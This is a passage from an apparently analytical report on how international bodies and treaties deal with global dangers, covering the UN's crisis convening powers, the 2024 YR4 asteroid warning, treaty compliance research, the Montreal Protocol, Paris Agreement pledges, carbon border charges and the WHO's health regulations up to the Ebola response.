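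The platform would have had no permanent staff and no power to give governments orders. Its main advantage would have been speed, because the Secretary-General could have called everyone together under procedures they had already accepted. But some states thought it gave too much discretion to one official, and worried that it could intrude on their sovereignty or duplicate the work of existing bodies. The concern about duplication had some merit, since the WHO already deals with pandemics and the Security Council with threats to peace, and rival meetings could waste time.

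In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international co-operation. Its Action 54 deals with "complex global shocks" but does not create an Emergency Platform. It recognises that the Secretary-General can convene states in a crisis, and calls for ideas on strengthening the UN's response within existing authority and in consultation with members. Although the text was cautious, Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause against UN intervention in domestic affairs. The General Assembly voted by 143 to 7 not to consider it.

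The Pact left the Secretary-General with much the same powers as before. The states removed the standing authorisation, and with it the expectation that leaders would attend a meeting when the Secretary-General called one. They also specified that an armed conflict is not in itself a complex global shock, although its effects may amount to one. A nuclear war that ruined harvests on several continents would probably qualify, but by then the most useful time for a meeting would have passed.

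The Secretary-General promised that by December 2025 he would complete standard procedures for the UN's own response to such shocks. These can settle which UN official does what, but they can't oblige a government to share vaccines or keep exporting food.

### Building norms

The UN can also give a platform to people who want to change what governments regard as acceptable. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how a norm spreads in three stages. First, campaigners persuade a few states to adopt it. If enough states adopt it, others follow quickly, partly because they want to be seen as respectable members of international society. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it.

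Women's suffrage followed this course. Campaigners took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to persuade twenty countries to let women vote, and each of those countries had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage movement. About 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years, some without any domestic pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that a norm rarely takes off before about a third of states have adopted it. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and in December more than 120 signed a treaty banning them. France and Britain produced mines, so their support in mid-1997 mattered more than that of a country that had never made or used any. The United States refused to join but felt obliged to explain why it needed mines in Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink regarded such explanations as evidence that a norm exists, because a government has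 no reason to justify conduct that nobody questions.

International organisations help by writing a norm down, which makes it clearer what counts as a violation. They can also collect and publicise information about offenders. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, was founded to promote rules for the treatment of wounded soldiers, and went on to teach those rules to armies and report breaches.

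The theory describes successes better than it predicts them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that many new norms never take off, and that scholars had no good account of when one would. The one-third figure is also a poor guide to a danger that a handful of states control. More than 70 states, over a third of the total, have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has any. Nuclear-armed states are the clearest example of what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose.

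A norm can also weaken when states feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the land mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. They had accepted the ban when a war with Russia seemed unlikely, but decided after the invasion of Ukraine that they might need the mines. Governments would face far more pressure to abandon a norm against a weapon they thought could decide a war.

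### Setting standards and procedures

Much of the daily work of UN agencies is writing technical rules. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, sets standards in areas such as air traffic control and pilots' licences. A state that does not follow a standard must tell the organisation how its own rules differ, so that other states know what to expect. Governments accept these standards because their aircraft need to land abroad, foreign aircraft need to land in their countries, and using different radio procedures, for instance, would endanger their own passengers.

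States largely follow standards of this kind without being forced to. Standards fail more often when a state can gain by ignoring them, as it might with safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A good international standard would still help a careful government that lacked the expertise to write its own, but it would do much less to restrain a reckless one.

Agreed procedures also help by settling in advance what should happen when there is no time to negotiate. If officials have already chosen the level of danger that triggers a warning, a government can't easily delay the warning to avoid embarrassment or protect trade. Any such level is somewhat arbitrary, but governments may find it easier to agree on one before they know whom it will affect.

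### Pooling money and skills

The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund collects voluntary contributions in advance, so aid workers can start spending within days of a disaster without waiting for an appeal. Small donors can contribute to relief in places where they have no staff, and every donor avoids the cost of running a separate operation. This works for ordinary disasters, which strike only part of the world at a time. In a global catastrophe, most donors would need help themselves, and money would be of little use if there were no food to buy.

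An international body can often draw on skills it could never afford to employ. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls this orchestration. The body looks for partners that already share its aim and offers them money, guidance or public approval. It cannot command them, so it has to keep them willing. In delegation, by contrast, a government hires an agent and can dismiss it for poor work. *Orchestration* (2015), a book chapter on the same theory, describes the method as common among international organisations but seldom studied.

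Orchestration suits bodies with narrow mandates, small budgets and watchful members. It can also get round a member's objections. For example, some governments wanted to remain the only source of reports about disease outbreaks in their countries. Once the internet made other sources available, the WHO encouraged new networks to spread information about outbreaks. Governments became aware of these networks only after the networks had proved useful against SARS, a dangerous respiratory disease that spread in 2003, and then approved them.

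People who distrust international organisations might see this as a warning, because WHO officials had started something that some of the organisation's members would have blocked. The WHO's defence is that the members could still have refused approval afterwards.

The method depends heavily on which partners are available. A body that must choose partners for their goodwill may end up with ones who can't do the job. Abbott and colleagues give the example of Kosovo, where foreign donors supported local groups that wanted to reconcile ethnic Albanians and Serbs. The groups had members from several ethnic communities and refused to take sides, so people on every side despised them and they had little influence.

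### Planetary defence and asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid defence involves all five functions, and the UN's partners in it are unusually capable. In 2013, the UN's space committee endorsed two groups. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA co-ordinates, connects observatories and specialists around the world. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies to prepare possible missions. The European Space Agency (ESA) chairs SMPAG, and the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs provides its secretariat.

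Both groups agreed in advance on when to act. IAWN issues a warning when an asteroid larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. SMPAG starts to consider a response when the chance is above 1 percent and the asteroid is larger than 50 metres. IFLScience's *Global Planetary Defense Protocols Now Active Following Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Discovery* adds that the possible impact must be within the next 50 years.

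On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed the Earth two days earlier. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed the discovery within hours, as did an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26-centimetre instrument. Centres run by NASA and ESA, and a third in Italy, then calculated the orbit separately. They first put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 0.05 percent.

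By 29 January 2025, the estimated chance of impact had passed the threshold for a warning. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance at 1.3 percent and the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact points lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. IAWN sent the warning to the UN space office, which passed it to all member states. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth Asteroids*, no earlier asteroid had met the reporting criteria since the General Assembly's 2015 resolution on the system.

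SMPAG met online on 31 January and in person on 5 February, when the chance of impact was 1.6 percent. It decided it was too early to recommend a mission and planned to review the matter when the asteroid faded from view in the spring.

The chance continued to rise and reached 3.1 percent on 18 February. The chance can rise like this even when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, lies somewhere on that line. The chance of a collision is then about 1.3 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2 percent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. This is the usual outcome, and 2024 YR4 had reached it by 23 February. IAWN's *Final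 Notification* (2025) put the chance at 0.004 percent and found no significant potential for an impact in the next century.

Borzych (2025) reviewed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. At least 63 observatories and other instruments published more than 500 observations, though 24 of those instruments supplied the most useful measurements of the asteroid's position. As the asteroid moved away, astronomers needed telescopes with mirrors more than 8 metres wide. Finally, the James Webb Space Telescope, which only a few rich countries could have built, narrowed the estimate of the asteroid's size to about 60 metres.

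| Step | Who did the work | What the UN contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the asteroid | NASA-funded telescope in Chile | Nothing |
| Tracking it | Observatories in many countries, then the Webb telescope | Endorsement of the network |
| Calculating the chance of impact | NASA, ESA and an Italian centre | Nothing |
| Choosing the warning thresholds | Specialists in IAWN and SMPAG | A committee in which states could review them |
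| Warning governments | IAWN wrote the notice | Its space office sent the notice to every member |
| Considering a mission | Space agencies in SMPAG | A secretariat |
| Launching a mission, had one been necessary | One or more space agencies | No spacecraft or authority to order a launch |

The UN did little of the technical work, but its role would have been hard to replace. If NASA had telephoned only US allies, it would not have reached every government along the possible path, and some of the others might have doubted a warning from the United States alone. The UN route and the three separate calculations gave governments less reason to suspect that one country was exaggerating or hiding the danger.

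In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this was orchestration with highly capable partners, though it is debatable who was orchestrating whom. NASA and ESA already wanted to find asteroids and paid for most of the means to do so. The UN gave their work legitimacy and reach that neither agency could have supplied, which is close to what Abbott and Snidal would expect powerful states to seek from an organisation.

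The success also came under favourable conditions. No government gains from an asteroid impact, and astronomers in one country can check the work of those in another. Nobody had to inspect a secret site or ask a rival to give anything up. Respondents to the 2024 survey had ranked events in space last for preparedness, which shows how much opinion can differ from performance. However, that category also included solar storms, and they answered before anyone had found 2024 YR4.

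The test would have been harder if the chance of impact had kept rising. The asteroid was due to disappear from view until 2028, so governments might have had to start building a spacecraft without knowing whether they needed it. Such a mission is feasible, since NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid, Dimorphos, by crashing a probe into it in 2022. But too weak a push could have moved the impact from one country to another. Most countries on the possible path could not have launched their own mission, and SMPAG had no authority to decide which of them should bear the risk. An asteroid of this size could destroy a city but not threaten humanity, so the episode tested the warning system far more than the world's ability to agree on a dangerous decision.

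Borzych's review also shows how much the asteroid warning system depends on the United States. Wildfires in Los Angeles destroyed the homes of 150 people at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced the lab to shut down a server. A new American administration, unfamiliar with the rules on notification, took office nine days before the first warning. The system coped with both, partly because Europe ran its own calculations. It will soon be busier, because NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope and the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should together find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers find now. IAWN (2025) told the UN's space committee that NEO Surveyor was on track for launch in autumn 2027.

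### Dependence on members' money

The UN's regular budget pays for its central staff, meetings and much of its political work. For 2026, the General Assembly approved 3.45 billion dollars, or about 42 cents per person worldwide. This was around 7 percent less than in 2025, and the UN abolished about 2,900 posts. The specialised agencies and peacekeeping missions have separate budgets.

UN members often pay their dues late or not at all. At the end of 2025 they owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion. Guterres warned them in January 2026 of "imminent financial collapse" and said the money could run out by July. A rule requiring the UN to return unspent money to its members was part of the problem. If some members don't pay, the UN has to spend less, and it may then owe its members credits for money it never received.

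The United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, more than any other member. By early February 2026, it owed about 2.2 billion dollars, including its bill for that year. In January, the administration had announced that the country would leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN, arguing that they wasted money or worked against American interests. US membership of the WHO ended the same month.

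This dependence affects each of the five functions differently. Assessment suffers when a government withdraws its scientists and data as well as its money. The American list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports rely on researchers whom the panel does not pay. Convening is fairly cheap, but a meeting about a global danger achieves less if one of the countries best able to reduce that danger stays away. The American departure from the climate convention also weakens the norm that large emitters should at least take part.

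Technical standards are less vulnerable to funding cuts where members need them for trade or travel, since a government that stopped paying for aviation rules would still want its aircraft to land abroad. Pooled funds are the most vulnerable because contributions are usually voluntary, and a government can cut them without breaking any obligation. Donors also often decide in advance what their money is for, so a fund may have plenty for last year's crisis and almost none for a danger that has not yet appeared.

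There is a case for letting members control the money, since nobody elects the UN's staff and a government that considers an agency wasteful has few other ways to make it reform. But this control belongs mainly to the largest payers. The UN would lose little if a small country withheld its share, whereas a country that pays a fifth of the budget can influence the staff without withholding anything, because they know how much the UN would lose if it did. Larger payments from China, which is now responsible for about 20 percent of the regular budget, would reduce the UN's dependence on the United States only by making it depend more on another great power.

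The UN's financial troubles threaten asteroid warnings less than most of its work, because its space office needs only a small staff to pass the warnings on. National and European agencies and universities own the expensive telescopes. A deep cut to NASA's search for asteroids would therefore do more harm than a similar cut at the UN.

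## Do agreements without enforcement change what states do?

Some agreements without enforcement change what states do, but usually by less than their record of compliance suggests, because governments tend to sign treaties that require what they already intended to do. The treaties with the clearest effects have given states another reason to comply, such as money or access to trade.

### Compliance and effect

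Suppose three states sign a treaty that limits each to 100 units of a pollutant a year.

| State | Emissions without the treaty | Emissions with the treaty | Complies? | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | Yes | None |
| B | 98 | 98 | Yes | None |
| C | 150 | 110 | No | Cut of 40 |

The treaty's whole effect came from state C, the only state that violated it. If C had refused to sign, compliance would have been perfect and the treaty would have achieved nothing, so counting violations can mislead about a treaty's effect. In practice, nobody can observe what a state would have emitted without the treaty.

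States may also obey a rule that is too weak to solve the problem. *On compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the international whaling convention, whose members kept fully to quotas that were too high, and the whale population crashed.

Researchers often measure a treaty's effect by comparing members with non-members, which can mislead because the states that join usually differ from the others to begin with. Statisticians call this a selection effect. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested how serious the problem can be. It added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), as a possible cause in 94 statistical analyses. These came from 16 published studies of subjects with little connection to trade, such as torture and literacy.

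Membership appeared statistically significant in about 34 percent of the analyses, compared with the 10 percent or so expected by chance if it had no effect. Taken at face value, the results meant that joining the trade system reduced torture by 4.3 percent and raised life expectancy by about 2 percent, and that membership of a treaty on trade in endangered species cut infant mortality by 8.1 percent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem, and some made it worse.

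A treaty can still be useful despite a selection effect. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to the political scientist Jana von Stein, Simmons and Hopkins argue that a treaty can both sort willing states from unwilling ones and hold the willing ones to their commitments. A government may sign because it favours a policy now, then find the policy harder to abandon when circumstances change.

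### Why states break their promises

Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, thought that states seldom break treaties deliberately to gain an advantage. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules, governments too weak to carry out their promises, and social or economic changes that nobody could control. They also thought the overall rate of compliance was impossible to measure. They therefore treated the idea that states generally comply as a starting assumption, but a more useful one than the assumption that states cheat whenever it benefits them.

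On this account, punishment is mostly the wrong remedy. It is expensive, only powerful states can impose it, and it may start prolonged retaliation. Chayes and Chayes preferred clearer procedures for settling disputes, money and technical help for weak governments, and more openness about what states are doing. A state has less to gain from a violation that it expects others to discover, even if nobody plans to punish it.

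Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the reason, since states may choose treaties that they can keep without enforcement. They imagined a school board member who hears orchestras from two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three quarters. Both orchestras play few wrong notes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals chose easier music.

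Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's "depth of cooperation" as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrated the link between depth and punishment with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the formulas they chose, but the general pattern is less sensitive to them.

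Some arms control agreements were easy to keep because they required little change. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, signed in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement would have allowed each side's total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

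Some later treaties are harder to reconcile with the argument of Downs and colleagues. One eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty cut warheads by about 40 percent, both without strong provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubted that these cuts were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet political system was collapsing. That explanation is weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The two sides admitted inspectors and destroyed about 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile.

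The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s is better evidence for Downs and colleagues. It required real restraint from rival navies, and several of them cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Misreading the treaty or being unable to build smaller ships doesn't explain violations that large.

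They also pointed out that governments strengthened enforcement when they deepened trade co-operation. Under GATT, a state that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments founded the WTO in 1995, they agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected, and that the winner could retaliate. But since December 2019 the WTO's appeals body has lacked the judges to hear cases because the United States blocked appointments, so a losing state can again avoid a binding ruling by appealing.

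Both sides have a case, because treaties fail for different reasons. Training inspectors might help a poor country keep a promise about laboratory safety, but it would not have kept the Japanese cruiser *Atago* within its treaty tonnage limit. A treaty requiring states to give up a weapon they thought decisive would be very deep, so the good record of shallow treaties is little reason to expect that states would keep it.

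### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their co-authors published a review of research on treaties in every field in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties among more than two countries. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, and the team analysed 53 treaties in all.

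Poirier and Hoffman summarised the results for officials in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect on average. Some studies linked treaties to harm. The Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with an increase in child labour.

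In treaties outside trade and finance, the team found that enforcement clauses were the only design choice associated with better results, unlike provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency. Poirier defined an enforcement clause as one that provides for a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority, such as a fine or expulsion. Trade treaties worked whether or not they had one. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to have larger effects, perhaps because negotiators at large meetings weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

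These findings favour Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, who had put much of their hope in transparency, but other research gives grounds for caution. Two of the largest beneficial effects in the review were falls in child labour and easier migration after countries joined GATT. Chaudoin and colleagues got similar results from a treaty that probably had nothing to do with the outcomes they measured. The apparent harm from human rights treaties may not be real either. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu, whose work Washington Monthly describes, argued that some states are more likely to sign such treaties, and that this probably explains why signatories seem to commit more abuses.

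The result for enforcement has the same weakness. A government that intends to comply loses little by accepting penalties, while one that intends to cheat will resist them. Treaties with penalties might therefore do better even if nobody ever used the penalties. The definition of enforcement also matters. The team's original plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" alongside fines as a form of enforcement, but many people would count it as transparency.

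Poirier and Hoffman found larger effects when researchers evaluated a treaty at its signing than at its ratification or entry into law. They suggest that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour by bringing officials into contact and attracting public attention. If so, agreements might have some effect without legal force. But a government that had already decided to change its behaviour would also change most around the time it signed.

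Trade treaties need no penalty clause, perhaps partly because members can punish each other informally, by raising their own tariffs when another state raises its tariffs. *Experimentally Testing the Effectiveness of Human Rights Treaties* points out that this kind of reciprocity is missing from human rights, since no government punishes a neighbour by mistreating its own citizens. It would also be missing from laboratory safety, because a state that relaxed its rules in response to a neighbour doing so would endanger itself. Arms control is more like trade in that states can retaliate, but retaliation there means a new arms race.

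Failing to measure a treaty's effect does not prove that it had none. Poirier and Hoffman say that some treaties may lack good studies. For very rare disasters, good studies may be impossible. Suppose a treaty halved the annual risk of nuclear war from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The chance of thirty years without such a war would rise from 74 percent to 86 percent. Because that outcome would be likely with or without the treaty, researchers who observed it could infer very little about whether the treaty had worked.

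### Trade, money and substitutes in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later changes required them to stop almost entirely.

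Trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then stop exporting CFCs to them, and later stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore reduced the market open to non-members. The restrictions also kept production from moving to non-members. Members could be expected to apply the restrictions because doing so protected their own firms from competitors who still used the cheaper chemicals.

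Financial help led poorer countries to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. Poorer countries also had ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for financial help. The fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million.

The change was also fairly cheap. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop replacements. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty probably sped up the development of replacements by assuring companies that there would be demand for them.

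*How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate* (Chemnick, 2022) also stresses this combination of near-universal membership, penalties and funding. Countries have ended more than 99 percent of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Setting the Stage for Climate Action Under the Montreal Protocol* (Eos). The International Science Council cites modelling in which the treaty prevents about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

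Downs and colleagues nevertheless classed the treaty as shallow. Like Barrett, they thought the main industrial countries would have cut their emissions anyway, and they noted that most of the cuts had come before states ratified it. This is a reasonable judgement of the treaty's first years, but they wrote in 1996, when poorer countries had barely begun to cut. The case for the treaty's effect rests more on those countries, which needed both the fund and the threat of losing trade to make cuts.

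Even the Montreal Protocol has had serious violations. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although production should have ended. Investigators traced the emissions to illegal manufacture for insulating foam in China. The Chinese government began a nationwide crackdown, and emissions fell again without other members needing to impose sanctions. Chayes and Chayes would have predicted this kind of response, though it helped that factories had a legal substitute and that anyone with the right instruments could detect the emissions from abroad.

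### National pledges under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. It is a binding treaty, but each government chooses its own target for cutting emissions and has no legal duty to meet it. Governments must submit a new plan every five years, report on their progress and accept review by experts. They also examine their collective progress every five years. A committee can discuss a country's failure to follow the procedures, but it must act in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way.

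The designers of the Paris Agreement accepted weak obligations in return for wide participation. They hoped that governments would set higher targets each time as technology became cheaper and other countries did more. Some governments have not even followed the timetable. Dawn's *World on track to dangerous warming, says UN* (2025) reports that only about a third of members had announced a target for 2035 by the end of September 2025, although all were required to. By October 2026, about two thirds had submitted one.

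The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges each year with what the temperature goals require. According to its latest findings, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Warming will now pass 1.5°C whatever governments do. To limit the peak to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, governments would have to cut emissions by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035. Their new plans, if fully carried out, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent. Emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above one that stays below 2°C.

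Existing policies fall only slightly short of the pledges. The next table compares UNEP's projections, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), with those in Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment from November.

| What governments do | Warming by 2100, UNEP | Warming by 2100, Climate Action Tracker |
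|---|---|---|
| Continue with current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet their binding long-term targets | Not compared | 2.1°C |
| Do everything they have announced | Not compared | 1.9°C |

Downs and colleagues would expect the small difference between the first two rows, because most governments' promises for 2035 go only slightly beyond what their policies would achieve anyway. Some targets are even weaker than current policies, and for those Climate Action Tracker uses the policy forecast instead. A much larger improvement depends on mid-century promises, which today's leaders will not have to keep.

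It is harder to say what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. In its 2025 report, UNEP credited the agreement with a "pivotal" role in lowering projections. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and governments would have wanted cheap electricity without a treaty. The agreement may have helped lower the price of that electricity by encouraging investment, so the two causes are hard to separate. Climate Action Tracker believes collective action has essentially stalled for the past five years.

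Simply copying the Montreal Protocol would not close the gap. Fossil fuels produce more than 70 percent of greenhouse gas emissions and supply energy to almost every industry, so replacing them affects far more companies and voters than replacing CFCs did. But the protocol's trade restrictions might be easier to copy.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A country keeps only a small share of the benefit of its own emission cuts, so it has little reason to pay for deep ones. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed making deep cuts worthwhile by penalising countries that refused to make them.

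Members of the club would agree on a minimum carbon price, which each could impose at home through a tax or a market in emission permits. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whether or not producing them caused much pollution. The tariff is meant to persuade countries to join, and a tax only on the carbon in traded goods would usually be too small to do that.

Suppose a country would lose 8 billion dollars a year by joining the club and sells its members 400 billion dollars' worth of goods. A 3 percent tariff would cost the country 12 billion dollars if its exporters bore the full cost, so it would do better to join. If it sold members only 100 billion dollars' worth, the tariff would cost 3 billion and it would stay out. A club therefore needs some large economies from the start, and the pressure on outsiders grows as more countries join, as it did under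 the Montreal Protocol.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the only stable groups made minimal emissions cuts. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of around 2 percent was enough to bring in nearly all the regions, and at $50 it took around 5 percent. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

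The threat is also easier to believe than a threat to stop cutting emissions, because moderate tariffs can benefit the countries that impose them as long as nobody retaliates, which Nordhaus's model assumes. But a large outsider such as the United States could respond with tariffs, and members might then lose more from the trade war than they gained from the club. A uniform penalty would also break existing WTO rules, so governments would have to change them. Poor countries could fairly object to paying a penalty over a problem that richer countries did most to cause.

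### The European Union's carbon border charge

No government has created Nordhaus's club, but the European Union (EU) now charges importers for the carbon emissions from making iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Under this policy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, importers only had to report emissions from October 2023 to the end of 2025. Imports since January 2026 have carried a charge, and importers will start buying certificates to cover it in February 2027, at a price linked to the EU's own carbon market.

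The charge will grow as EU factories lose the free permits they now receive. Suppose the carbon price is 75 euros per tonne, a foreign factory emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and the EU's benchmark for free permits is 1.4 tonnes. In 2026, the importer pays for the 0.6 tonnes above the benchmark and for 2.5 percent of the benchmark itself, or about 48 euros per tonne of steel. In 2034, when free permits end, the importer will pay for all 2 tonnes, or 150 euros.

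Importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A foreign government can therefore choose whether its steelmakers pay the EU or pay a carbon tax at home, which gives it a reason to introduce one. In July 2025 Türkiye, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law to set up a carbon market. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the same year, and the United Kingdom plans a similar border charge from January 2027. These decisions suggest that the pressure works, but here too some governments might have acted anyway. Chinese officials had planned to include more industries long before the charge began.

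The pressure also varies by country. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and India has objected strongly. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States more flexibility in how it applies the charge, as part of a wider trade deal. Türkiye has much less power to bargain for exceptions.

The border charge's direct effect on the climate is likely to be small. In 2024 the Asian Development Bank estimated that it would cut global emissions by less than 0.2 percent, compared with an EU carbon price of 100 euros a tonne and no border charge. A foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, and the charge does not cover coal that a country burns to light its own homes. Nordhaus's uniform tariff would avoid both problems, but with a greater risk of retaliation.

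For other global dangers, the method depends on whether outsiders can see what a state is doing. European officials can estimate the emissions from a steelworks and check the company's records. They could not set a charge on a secret weapons programme, though they could restrict trade with a country that refused inspection. Such restrictions would work best against a state that needed the European market more than it wanted the weapon.

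## How have health rules and the ban on biological weapons worked in practice?

Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO can warn the world about an epidemic even if the country where it began wants to keep it quiet. In practice, the WHO was slow to declare emergencies over Ebola and COVID-19, and many governments did little when the warnings came. The ban on biological weapons has no comparable warning system, because no international body is responsible for looking for violations.

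### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties, including nearly every country in the world. WHO members rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Amendments take effect for each party unless it rejects them by a deadline. The latest text is in the WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

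Each party must be able to detect unusual outbreaks and assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Its officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If they answer yes to any two, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours. They must always report even a single case of smallpox or a new subtype of human influenza.

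The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments. It asks the state concerned to confirm them, and the state has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. The WHO then offers help, which may include a team of experts. If the state refuses and the danger is great enough, the WHO should tell other governments what it has learned. Before the latest amendments, the Regulations only permitted this.

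The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that could spread disease to other countries and may need a co-ordinated response. The Director-General must consult the affected state and a committee of experts, but makes the final decision. The state can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it or postpone the committee's meeting.

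After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations, for example on screening travellers. The recommendations, which the Regulations define as "non-binding advice", lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A state may take stricter measures if it has scientific grounds and no milder measure would be enough. If it turns travellers or goods away, or holds them for more than 24 hours, it must explain why, and the WHO may ask it to reconsider.

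The WHO therefore can't enter a country or take samples from its hospitals without permission, and it can't fine a country for hiding an outbreak. Its main way to put pressure on a secretive government is to tell other governments what it knows. But it depends on that government for most of its information, so it has reason to avoid a quarrel.

### Ebola in West Africa

The Ebola epidemic in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone began in December 2013. More than 28,600 people caught the disease and over 11,300 died. By the end of March 2014 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was warning that the outbreak was unprecedented, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August.

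The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), made up of outside experts appointed by the Director-General, called the delay unjustifiable. Experienced WHO staff had sent warnings from the field, but senior leaders either did not receive them or did not see how serious they were. Those leaders were reluctant to challenge governments, worried about harming the affected economies, and remembered the criticism the WHO had received for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009.

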